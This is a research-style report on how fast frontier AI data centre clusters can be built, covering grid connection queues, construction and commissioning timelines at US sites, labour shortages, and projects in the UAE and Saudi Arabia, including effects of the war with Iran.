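It also dealt mainly with power plants and batteries, while the queue of consumers kept growing. Offers to large consumers rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, according to an Ofgem consultation cited in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026). About 73 GW of that was for 315 data center projects, including 40 of at least 500 MW each. Only about 2 GW of data centers were connected. A comparison in the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*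 implies that Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW, so most of these projects can't go ahead. Ofgem has proposed a fee to discourage speculative projects.

Germany's four transmission operators also began ranking applicants by readiness in 2026. They received 346 requests for 147 GW in the first half of the year, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to secure transmission grid connections for data centres and industry* (2026). Batteries made up 141 of the 179 requests in the area of one operator, 50Hertz. The economy ministry plans a law to secure grid access for data centers and industry. It is too early to measure any effect on waiting times.

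### Ways around the queue

A builder can take over a site that already has a large grid connection. Closed coal power stations are the best candidates, because many had lines for a gigawatt or more. Britain's last coal station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, had a capacity of 2 GW when it shut in 2024. The French utility EDF has offered developers land beside its power plants and expects the existing connections to save them several years.

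The lines at a closed power station were built to carry power out. When a 2 GW station closes and a 1.2 GW cluster opens in its place, the surrounding network loses 2 GW of supply and gains 1.2 GW of demand, a change of 3.2 GW. The grid operator has to study this change like any other application. The operator may also have promised the spare capacity to a battery or wind farm, and the right to use the connection can lapse after the station closes.

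An aluminium smelter already draws a large, steady load, so replacing one with computers changes the network much less than connecting a new load of the same size, but few smelters are large enough. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so a smelter would need to produce 750,000 tonnes a year to use as much electricity as a 1.2 GW cluster. The largest in the European Union, at Dunkirk, produces less than 300,000 tonnes. Ordinary factories have far smaller supplies. The old appliance factory that xAI used in Memphis had a supply of only 8 MW.

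Developers can also shorten the wait by accepting interruptible supply. Under a "non-firm" agreement, the grid operator connects the site before finishing the reinforcements and may cut the site's power when the network is under stress. The IEA estimates that such agreements could connect 750–900 GW of the advanced-stage projects now waiting worldwide. BCG's *Powering AI Through Grid-Positive Data Centers* recommends them as a way to get sites online years sooner.

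Agreeing to cut power use at certain times in exchange for an earlier connection is usually worthwhile for an AI cluster. Epoch AI describes arrangements in which a data center sharply reduces its load for 1% to 5% of the time. At 5%, that is 18 days a year, or about three months over five years. A cluster that starts two years earlier gains far more computing time than it loses, and operators can save a training run's progress and resume it after an interruption. A site that has kept its temporary turbines or batteries might not need to stop at all. The Gulf is well suited to such agreements because air conditioning makes demand much higher in summer than in winter, so power plants and lines have spare capacity for much of the year.

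Ember has suggested that phased and non-firm connections could cut the time in the queue to one year, according to BeBeez. That is plausible for the queue alone, but the site still needs transformers, and a buyer without a fast supplier will wait two or three years for them. These connections work best where a suitable substation already exists.

### National grid size

A country's total electricity supply matters more for how many clusters it can host than for whether it can host one. Epoch AI expects all AI data centers in the United States to need 20–30 GW by late 2027. It calculates that 30 GW would be about 2.5% of power generation in China and 90% in the United Kingdom. These percentages use each country's average output in 2024, which is well below what its power plants could produce if they all ran at once.

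One frontier-scale cluster, at about 1.2 GW, needs a twenty-fifth of 30 GW, so its share is a twenty-fifth as large.

| Country | 30 GW as a share of average generation | One 1.2 GW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| United States | 5% | 0.2% |
| Japan | 25% | 1% |
| France | 50% | 2% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 3.6% |

Britain could therefore generate enough power for one frontier-scale cluster, or even a few. The obstacle is delivering a gigawatt to one place, which national totals don't measure. A site beside a strong substation in France may connect sooner than one in a crowded part of a much larger grid.

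A cluster's total power demand matters more in small countries. By rough calculation, one such cluster would use about 5% of average generation in Malaysia, 6% in the UAE, 13% in Finland and 30% in Ireland. Data centers already use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity, and the government would have to plan new power stations to supply the cluster.

National electricity supply also matters to any country that wants to keep up with the largest AI site. Power at that site has been growing 2.3-fold a year. Two more years at that rate would raise it from 1.2 GW to 6.3 GW, about 19% of Britain's average electricity output but only 0.5% of China's. The American sites now under construction suggest slower growth, but Britain would still run short of national supply long before China did.

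## Building the halls and bringing the machine into service

A builder with chips on order and power on the way still has to put up halls for about 5,600 racks and get the racks working as one machine. On open land in the United States, the fastest large projects have taken about 16 months from land clearing to the first working building, and 25 to 29 months to reach 1 GW of facility power. The walls and roof take only a few months, and wiring, pipework and testing take much of the rest.

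### From permits to a finished roof

The developer first secures the land, checks the soil and drainage, and applies for planning and building permits. It usually also needs an air-quality permit for its backup generators and any gas turbines. While officials consider the applications, engineers can design the halls and order transformers and other equipment that takes a long time to arrive.

Permitting time varies more than the time for any later step. Texas approved a 360 MW gas plant for Stargate Abilene six days after the developer, Crusoe, applied, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A Stargate site in New Mexico has had far more trouble, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The plans for its two gas plants drew about 7,200 public comments, and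 in April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells. But those also need gas, and in March the state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land. Oracle has promised delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect no power there before 2029. They also note that a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery.

Once permits are granted, crews level the ground, bury the pipes and cables, and pour the foundations while factories make the steel frame and concrete wall panels. Most electrical equipment has to stay dry, so it can't be installed until the roof is on. The times below are rough industry figures for one building of about 100 MW.

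| Step | Usual time | What can go on at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 3–12 months; years if opponents fight the project | Equipment orders |
| Clearing and levelling | 2–4 months | Detailed design |
| Foundations and buried pipes | 2–4 months | Factory work on frame and walls |
| Frame, walls and roof | 3–6 months | Chillers and generators outside |
| Electrical and cooling plant | 5–9 months | The end of work on the shell |
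| Racks and network cabling | 1–3 months | Testing of power and cooling |
| Commissioning | 3–6 months | Rack installation in other halls |

If each step after permitting takes the middle of its estimated range, the steps add up to two years. Abilene's first building took 16 months because many of the steps overlapped. Crews started on the building about three months after they began clearing land, and the first racks arrived while crews were still working on it.

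A campus saves more time because each crew can move on to the next building. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, seven buildings were running at Amazon's Indiana site in September 2025, crews were installing generators at the next eight, the sixteenth had just got its roof, and two more were going up.

### Fitting out the halls

Inside the shell, electricians install transformers, switchgear and backup batteries between the substation and the racks. Thick metal bars above the racks carry the current to each one. Pipefitters lay the cooling circuits between the racks and the chillers outside, then flush the pipes for days because a little dirt can block the sub-millimetre channels in the metal plates on the chips.

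The racks arrive assembled and weigh about 1.4 tonnes each. Epoch AI allows about three months for the first building at Abilene to receive its 50,000 GPUs, which is roughly 700 racks, or almost eight a day. At that pace, a frontier-scale cluster's 5,600 racks would take two years, so a builder who wants to finish sooner has to fill several buildings at once.

### What factory-built parts save

Builders increasingly buy electrical and cooling equipment as modules, which a factory has already assembled on steel frames, wired and tested. Site crews set each module on a slab and connect it. This saves time because the factory can begin work before construction starts on site, and it moves skilled labour from the site to the factory.

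Newer building methods probably save a few months. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used weekly satellite images to follow 138 US projects due in 2025, totalling 9 GW. The median build was five months shorter than in the company's older data, and large campuses now took no longer than mid-sized ones. SynMax credits standard modular designs, precast concrete and temporary structures. The company sells such forecasts and left extreme delays out of the median, so five months is best read as the saving on a project that goes fairly well.

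Prefabrication saves less time than developers hope. For example, DataOne planned to finish a 50 MW building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast walls and prefabricated equipment. The shell went up very quickly, but late suppliers delayed the project by two months, and the mechanical and electrical work took far longer than the shell. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the building took 10 to 11 months, which they still consider very fast.

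Some modules also contain the computers. Crusoe makes container-sized units of about 1 MW, with racks already inside, that it can deploy in as little as three months, according to Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*. A gigawatt site would need about a thousand of them, and Ambition Capital expects sites of that size to keep using proper buildings.

Meta has cut the time for building the shell the most. At one site it cleared land in late April 2025 and had the first of its weatherproof tents standing eight weeks later. The tents use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators, so Meta accepts more interruptions to build faster (Data Centre Magazine, 2026).

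At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, however, finished tents have had to wait for electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* records that twelve tents in the north of the site looked complete in August 2026, but the gas plant for the first six was not due until November. The plant for the other six may not be ready until mid-2028, so tents that Meta built in months could stand idle for almost two years.

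### Epoch AI's study of build times

The most detailed public evidence on whole projects comes from Epoch AI, which followed a group of large US sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and others. It dated three milestones at each:

- Construction start: the first land clearing or building work visible in satellite images or recorded in local permits.
- First operation: the first sign of a live electrical load, or a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place.
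- 1 GW: the earliest date on which total facility power reaches a gigawatt, even if the campus is unfinished.

The satellite images also show the cooling equipment from which the analysts estimate power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI tested the cooling model on a Google building in Omaha with seven towers, each with two large fans. The model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in the building's permit. Infrared drone video can provide another check. At Prometheus in August 2026, it showed that turbines making up about 69% of one gas plant's capacity were running and that four of the six tents the plant served were giving off heat.

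In November 2025, Epoch AI published a range of one to 3.6 years for the time from construction start to 1 GW of facility power. The figures were largely forecasts, since Epoch AI expected no site to reach 1 GW before January 2026. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. The longest times include sites that changed purpose partway through. Prometheus began as a conventional data center, and Meta redirected it to frontier AI only in early 2025, according to GlobeSt.

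The dates can be wrong for several reasons. Detailed images are sporadic, and the coarser ones that arrive every three days may show only cloud. When a site first appears to exceed 1 GW, it may already have reached 1.2 or 1.5 GW. The cooling model can be off by a factor of two if the fans run faster or slower than assumed, although the errors Epoch AI could check were no larger than 1.5-fold. Choosing the wrong type of equipment can cause larger errors. For example, the model for cooling towers put one Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an impossible 1.5 GW. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling units, so the estimates for New Carlisle depend on other evidence. Permit records differ by location, which makes the method harder to use outside the United States.

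The default of 150 days from finished roof to first operation is another weak point, because Epoch AI's own later records suggest that very large sites take longer.

| Building | Roof finished | In service | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle 11 | May 2025 | December 2025 | 7 months |
| New Carlisle 16 | September 2025 | March 2026 | 6 months |
| Abilene 4 | By September 2025 | May 2026 | At least 8 months |
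| Fairwater Atlanta 4 | October 2025 to February 2026 | June 2026 | 4–8 months |
| Prometheus 18 (tent) | By October 2025 | November 2026 | At least 13 months, partly waiting for power |

Most of the in-service dates are estimates too. For New Carlisle's last two buildings, analysts started from the 150-day rule and added four months for commissioning and unfinished cooling units, so their dates can't be used to test the rule.

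### How the 2025 projections turned out

In the same November 2025 announcement, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power during 2026. Three did, each two to four months late. Only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle also passed 1 GW of IT power, both in the autumn. The facility figures below are the late-November estimates of IT power multiplied by the default overhead factors (1.2 or 1.4), except at Abilene, where Epoch AI puts each of the eight buildings at 147 MW.

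| Site | Work began | Projected date for 1 GW | Actual date | Facility power, late November | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 1,240 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | February 2026 | April–June 2026 | 1,740 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | March 2026 (borderline) | Not reached | 760–890 MW | 636 MW |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | May 2026 | Not reached | 810–950 MW | 676 MW |
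| Abilene | May 2024 | July 2026 | November 2026 | 1,180 MW | 824 MW |

The date Abilene reaches 1 GW depends on the power of each building, for which the available sources give figures from 139 to 190 MW. At 190 MW each, the site would have passed 1 GW in September, when Oracle said that six buildings were ready.

Prometheus fell furthest short. The earlier projection was more than 1,360 MW by late 2026, and the site has 30 to 40% less. Part of the difference comes from a correction in April, when Epoch AI removed six buildings that turned out not to belong to the AI cluster. That cut the planned computing capacity by only about a sixth, so late power plants and unfinished buildings probably explain much of the rest. Prometheus should pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2027.

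The Atlanta site has reached its full planned size without passing 1 GW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* shows that the site's first two buildings took 30 months from land clearing to operation. Two more buildings are going up there, but Microsoft may not be their tenant.

Fairwater Wisconsin, the other large Microsoft site, started almost on time but will finish late. The November 2025 forecast had the first phase running in March 2026 and the whole site in September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the first building to April 2026 and now projects the last ones for May 2028, after Microsoft redesigned the later phase. w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule* (2026) reports Microsoft's June announcement that Fairwater was "fully operational" ahead of schedule. Microsoft must have meant only the first building,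 with 369 MW of a planned 2,263 MW, because the second was still an unfinished shell in May.

Colossus 2, with no grid supply, took 13 to 15 months to reach 1 GW of facility power. New Carlisle, which used grid power, took 25 months, and Abilene, which used both grid power and on-site turbines, took 29. New Carlisle was the first site to reach a gigawatt, which Cleanview takes as a warning about on-site turbines, but it had started a year before Colossus 2.

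Sites that started later don't look faster. Five other Stargate campuses, each planned for 1.2 to 2.2 GW of facility power, broke ground between mid-2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that all five will finish in late 2028. That is about three years from groundbreaking to full size for each campus.

Analysts disagree about how common delays are. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) cites the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected 30 to 50% of the US projects due in 2026 to be late, compared with 26% in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports a similar estimate based on SynMax's data, that about 40% could miss their dates by more than three months. Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline counts speculative announcements. Their own forecast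 for the big cloud companies' sites had moved by only about 1% in six months.

Both sides could be right about different projects. SynMax found that developers had announced almost 600 projects totaling more than 30 GW for 2026, of which about 10 GW was likely to arrive. A project with land, power, permits and equipment on order usually gets built, often some months late. If a project lacks these, its announcement is a poor guide to when, or whether, the cluster will run.

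### Commissioning and what delays it

Engineers test a data center in stages. They check the main equipment at the factory and again on delivery, start each machine on its own, and then test each system, such as the cooling for one hall. In the last stage, they run everything together at full load, with electric heaters in place of servers, and cut the main power supply to see whether the backup takes over. Repeating the tests after a failure can add weeks.

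Satellite images give a rough idea of how long it takes to bring a hall into service. The fourth building at Fairwater Atlanta seemed to have all its mechanical equipment in February 2026, was probably still being commissioned in mid-May, and began operating in June.

The computers can also cause problems, mainly because they have so many parts. A standard Nvidia rack has 27 liquid-cooled trays with two hose connections each, so 5,600 racks have about 300,000 connections. If one in ten thousand leaked, crews would have 30 leaks to find, each of which could damage a rack worth millions of dollars. Press reports in 2025 described leaks, overheating and faulty links between chips in the first GB200 racks. Suppliers took months to fix these problems.

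Network faults are harder to find than leaks. A frontier-scale cluster with as many links per chip as the first Colossus would have about 440,000 links. A dirty connector may slow a link without breaking it, and that is enough to delay a training run. Technicians therefore test links individually and then run trial jobs on larger and larger groups of racks.

During burn-in, operators run the chips at full load for several days so that weak ones fail before real work begins, but some faults always remain. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. More than half came from the GPUs or their memory. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 400,000 chips would have one about every eight minutes. Operators need spare racks and software that can restart a job quickly, and they have to test both before the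 cluster is useful.

A new generation of chips can force the builder to change the halls, because denser racks need thicker power bars, wider pipes, stronger floors and sometimes a different voltage. Core Scientific was preparing a site in Denton, Texas, for the cloud company CoreWeave when problems with the GB200 led to a redesign. Permits, weather and construction problems added to the delay. In October 2025, Knuhtsen and colleagues saw that several buildings still had no chillers, too late for the site to deliver the promised 250 MW by the end of the year. A builder outside the United States who waits two years for chips runs a higher risk of such changes, because the halls may be finished before anyone knows exactly which racks will go into them.

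Problems can continue after the official opening. During its first winter, Abilene went offline for days at a time because of faults in power and cooling equipment, according to reporting cited by Cleanview.

### Electricians and pipefitters

Large data center projects employ 1,500 to 3,000 workers at their peak and sometimes 4,000, according to ThinkSet. Abilene had about 3,000 on site in July 2025, and Meta expects 5,000 construction jobs at Hyperion, its much larger campus in Louisiana. Counts by trade are rare, but if electricians make up between a third and a half of the workforce during fit-out, a gigawatt site needs roughly 1,000 to 2,000 of them at its peak, along with several hundred pipefitters and welders.

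According to the electricians' union, the IBEW, electrical work accounts for 45 to 70% of construction costs (Fortune, 2026). Those costs include expensive equipment, so electricians make up a smaller share of the workforce.

Electricians are the scarcest trade, followed by pipefitters and other mechanical workers, according to the recruitment company Classet. In the United States, the shortage is worst where data centers cluster, including Northern Virginia, Phoenix, Dallas, Atlanta and Columbus, according to BuildCentral's *How the Data Center Boom Is Changing Construction Labor Demand in 2026*. At remote sites, the problem is that few skilled workers live nearby. The union branch near Hyperion has 500 members, and IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge* reports that nearly all who want work already have it. OpenAI has told the White House that its planned sites alone would need about a fifth of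 the country's existing skilled tradespeople, according to Quartz.

Rich developers can usually outbid other employers. The Abilene site offered electricians twice what local subcontractors could pay, one builder told The Texas Tribune. The higher wages are worthwhile because delay costs more. A month's delay on a 60 MW facility costs $14.2 million, according to an estimate quoted by Classet, which would be about $240 million for a gigawatt. Paying 1,500 electricians an extra $10,000 each for that month would cost $15 million.

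Outside the United States, Europe has the most obvious shortage of skilled tradespeople. The European Labour Authority has repeatedly listed electricians and pipefitters among the continent's hardest-to-fill occupations. Gulf contractors are used to bringing in large crews from South Asia, but few specialists anywhere have commissioned liquid-cooled halls at this scale, and most of them work on American sites. A builder in a country with few electricians can buy more of the plant as finished modules, so that workers abroad do much of the wiring.

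## Projects in the Gulf

The Gulf states have much of what a developer needs to build quickly: money, land, gas, imported labour and governments that can put one project ahead of others. Their largest AI project, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, is so a good test of how fast a cluster can be built outside the United States. Its first two buildings took 18 months to build, close to the American pace. But the developer has barely started on the other 80% of the planned gigawatt, and the site probably won't hold a million H100-equivalents (H100e) before late 2028. Saudi Arabia has announced more capacity but started building later.

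### The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi

The US and UAE presidents unveiled the first phase of a 5 GW campus on 15 May 2025, during Donald Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the event as breaking ground on this phase, a 1 GW data center. A week later, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* said 200 MW of the gigawatt was expected to go live in 2026. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and its subsidiary Khazna Data Centers is building it. Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are the other partners.

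Land clearing began on 9 June 2025, a little after the ceremony, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. A satellite image from 16 November showed two partly built buildings and no clear sign of any others.

Khazna had plenty of workers and had bought equipment early. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) reports that more than 5,000 people were on site in December 2025. Abilene had about 3,000 in July 2025, for a cluster four times the size of these two buildings. tbreak's *G42* reports that equipment with long delivery times had reached the Khazna site by October 2025. If that included large transformers, which normally take two to three years to arrive, Khazna must have ordered them well before the ceremony or taken them over from another project.

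The target date for the 200 MW slipped during 2026. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, head of the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, promised that it would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. By June, the forecast was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In early September, Khazna was still aiming to have it running in the fourth quarter. On 8 December, Khazna announced that the two buildings were finished, but Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was only then entering commissioning.

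| Date | Months from land clearing | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2025 | −1 | Ceremony in Abu Dhabi |
| 9 June 2025 | 0 | Land clearing begins |
| 16 November 2025 | 5 | Two buildings partly constructed |
| 30 September 2026 | 16 | Last day of Al Mubarak's target quarter |
| 8 December 2026 | 18 | Khazna reports both buildings finished |
| March–June 2027 | 21–24 | First operation, if commissioning takes the usual three to six months |

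The buildings were a little over two months behind Al Mubarak's target. OpenAI had originally promised that 200 MW would be live in 2026, and Khazna had about three weeks left to meet that deadline. A few halls might start by then, but the full 200 MW will probably be two to five months late.

That is still reasonably fast. Stargate Abilene in Texas had its first two buildings, with 206 MW, in service 19 months after land clearing, so Abu Dhabi is likely to be only two to five months slower. The two projects differ much more in their progress beyond the first buildings. When Abilene opened its first building, at 16 months, its fourth already had a roof, and all eight were running at 29 months. At 18 months, Khazna was only bringing in people and equipment for its next phase.

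The meaning of "first phase" has changed, which makes progress look greater than it is. In May 2025 the Commerce Department used the term for the whole gigawatt, but Al Mubarak later used it for 200 MW. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that the two buildings are finished, and a photo caption below that says the first phase is complete, which is true only of the 200 MW version.

### From 200 MW to a gigawatt

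Epoch AI's median estimate is that the site will reach 1 GW of IT power on 1 January 2028, with about 2,021,000 H100e and a capital cost of $37.9 billion. In the optimistic case, Khazna starts eight more 100 MW buildings in December 2025 and builds them all at the same time in a year and a half, as Epoch assumed for the first two. The cluster would then reach 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch added a few months to that date because it thought it more realistic that crews would start the buildings over several months, as at Abilene.

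The assumed starting date was too early. Khazna was still mobilising for the next phase in December 2026, whereas the optimistic case assumed that work on all eight buildings would be under way a year earlier. The assumed building time also looks too short, because the first two buildings took a year and a half to finish and still need commissioning.

The corrected estimate, using the same method, is that the site will reach a gigawatt between October 2028 and January 2029 if all eight buildings start in January 2027 and take 21 to 24 months, including commissioning. Staggered starts would push this to about spring 2029. G42 expected the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Counting from October 2025, that would be October 2028, which is compatible with the early end of the estimate.

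The site should reach a million H100e before it reaches a full gigawatt, because later buildings will hold better chips. Epoch expects the first 200 MW to provide 253,000 H100e, or about 1,270 per megawatt. The other 800 MW would have to provide 1,768,000, or 2,210 per megawatt. At that rate, each later 100 MW building would add about 221,000 H100e, and the fourth would take the site past a million, at 600 MW. If Khazna starts those four buildings together in January 2027, they would be running around the end of 2028. The project would then take 40 to 43 months from land clearing to a million H100e, compared with 29 months at Abilene and about 15.5 at Colossus 2.

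Epoch's compute estimate of 1,768,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) also depends on chip supply. The page cites reported export agreements that would let G42 or Oracle buy 100,000 of the latest Nvidia chips a year. Two years of purchases, or 200,000 chips, would meet the estimate if each chip provided about 8.8 H100e, which is roughly what Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips offer. The same number of GB300s would supply less than a third of the estimate.

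All these dates are uncertain, mainly because the latest detailed image of the site is from November 2025, although Epoch updated its page a year later. Khazna may have laid foundations since then that no public source has recorded. If so, the next buildings could be several months further along than the December announcement suggests.

### Ajman and other sites in the UAE

Khazna's previous large project gives some idea of how much its schedules can slip. In October 2024 the company announced a 100 MW AI data center in Ajman, a small emirate north-east of Dubai. *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center* (Alnaqbi, 2025) describes it as the largest single data center building in the country. It has 20 halls of 5 MW each (S&P Global, 2025).

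According to Jain's *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, builders started work on the data center in October 2024 and originally planned to finish in the third quarter of 2025. Khazna is now due to deliver it in December 2026. Construction would then take 26 months instead of 11 or 12, a delay of about 15 months on a site a tenth the size of Stargate UAE. Only part of the building may be ready by then, since Jain gives December as the date for a first stage of 30 MW.

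In 2025, Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* gave December 2026 as the date for Ajman's initial stage. The war with Iran doesn't explain the delay, because it began months later. The steel frame was already complete when the article appeared, so most of the remaining time must have gone on the electrical and cooling plant, on computers or on waiting for one of them. Khazna has not said which.

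Epoch compared the two Stargate buildings in Abu Dhabi with a building in Ajman. In November 2025 the Stargate buildings looked only three to six months behind, although they had started eight months later. Epoch concluded that they were moving faster and that all three buildings would be operating by December 2026. Epoch was roughly right about construction but allowed too little time for commissioning in Abu Dhabi.

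Judging by Ajman, the next eight buildings could take longer than the first two, which had the attention of two governments and a workforce of thousands. If they take as long as Ajman, a batch started in January 2027 would be ready in March 2029.

No other known site in the UAE comes close to frontier scale. Microsoft is adding 200 MW through Khazna as part of a $15.2 billion commitment to the country, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). Centix Global AI plans another 200 MW in Al-Ain, but MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reports only a framework agreement, signed by December 2026.

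### What the war with Iran changed

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. These sites were much smaller than a frontier-scale cluster, but the disruption showed that repairs could take many months.

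In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared the regional operations of 18 American technology companies legitimate targets, as ifeng's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) reports. Oracle and Cisco, both partners in Stargate UAE, were among them. In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

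Work on the campus continued. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, describes measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. The danger remains. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them. Iran and the United States exchanged new strikes shortly before the report appeared in early September.

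A week later, Reuters reported that the UAE was redesigning the 5 GW project. Its account, in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), relies on six people who spoke anonymously, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country in place of one large campus. Officials were also considering:

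- air defences against drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their electronics
- blast-resistant concrete, with extra backup power and cooling
- underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's

Reuters could not find out how close the plan was to completion or how it would affect costs and dates. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details. Neither statement rules out a delay to the later parts of the campus.

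The two finished buildings give a rough upper limit on the war's effect so far. Al Mubarak set the third-quarter target before the war, and Khazna finished a little over two months after that target. Even if the war caused all of that slippage, it delayed the first 200 MW by a few months at most, unless the builders had been ahead of schedule. Three large sites in the United States, which were not under attack, passed a gigawatt of facility power two to four months later than Epoch had projected.

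The redesign most likely concerns a different part of the project from Khazna's announcement in December that it was mobilising for the next phase. Two people told Reuters that the first phase, the 1 GW Stargate cluster, would go ahead at the campus with added protection, while the rest would move elsewhere. The eight buildings still to come are part of that first gigawatt. If this reading is right, the war will leave one frontier-scale cluster at the campus and spread the other 4 GW across other sites.

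Dispersing those 4 GW would make them slower to build and less useful for the largest training runs. Each site would need its own high-voltage substation, cooling plant and security, and excavating underground halls would add more time. If the sites were a few hundred megawatts each, a developer would have to join several over long-distance links to match a single American campus. No company has yet linked sites this way at frontier scale. Scattered sites would still work about as well as a single one for answering users' queries.

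The war could also affect who is willing to use the buildings. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, told Bloomberg that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects risked becoming high-tech property with no servers in it. An adviser to data center operators in the Gulf said local investors had not lost interest but foreign ones were divided, with some waiting to see what happens. OpenAI has cut back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries, and the Abu Dhabi project has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. Khazna reports no drop in customer demand.

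### Power for the campus

The partners plan to supply the campus with nuclear, solar and gas power. No public report cites electricity as a cause of the delay to the first buildings. Their 200 MW is a modest load for a national grid, but it is large compared with what the country's data centers already use. Chambers cites a Wood Mackenzie estimate that all data centers in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, or roughly 2% of the country's electricity. With cooling, the two new buildings could use 2.1 to 2.5 terawatt-hours a year, almost as much as all the existing ones together.

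The same estimate implies that the UAE uses about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A gigawatt of IT power would need 10.5 to 12.3 terawatt-hours a year, or 7 to 8% of that total. If the government assigned Masdar's solar and battery project, due in 2027, to the campus, its constant 1 GW would support about 710 to 830 MW of IT power, which is most of the load. The state's utilities could supply the rest from existing gas plants or from turbines they have already ordered. So electricity should be available before the eight remaining buildings are ready.

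Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full 5 GW campus would use a quarter as much power as the UAE uses now, about what the country's four nuclear reactors produce. That estimate holds only if the 5 GW includes cooling and the machines run somewhat below full load. If 5 GW means IT power, the campus could need 35 to 40% of current national demand. The UAE would have to build new power stations for it, and large turbines ordered today would arrive in 2031 or later.

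### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain plans more than 6 GW of computing capacity and told Bloomberg in September that the war had not put it behind schedule. Its individual projects are much smaller and at an early stage.

Construction has begun on the largest of these projects, MEED reported on 1 September (*Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). Humain and a local developer, DataVolt, are building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, the industrial port of the new city of Neom on the Red Sea. DataVolt is trying to shorten the development time of its $1 billion data center there (Martin, *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM*, 2026). Humain announced its first customer for the campus, the cloud company Nebius, in October,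 after construction had started (Arab News, *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*, 2026).

Humain was still hiring builders. In August it raised a design and construction contract with the Saudi company Al-Moammar from 50 to 250 MW, in phases, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026). In October it invited bids for a 100 MW site in Riyadh that could later double, a contract worth about $1 billion according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). If Humain picks a builder in early 2027 and the work goes as fast as in Abu Dhabi, the Riyadh site will open around the end of 2028.

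| Project | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's national plan | More than 6,000 MW | A target, with no public list of sites that adds up to it |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 1,500 MW | First 100 MW under construction |
| Al-Moammar contract | 250 MW | Awarded, to be built in phases |
| Al-Saad site, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 | Out to tender |
| Amazon's AI zone | Up to 50 MW | Promised by 2028 |

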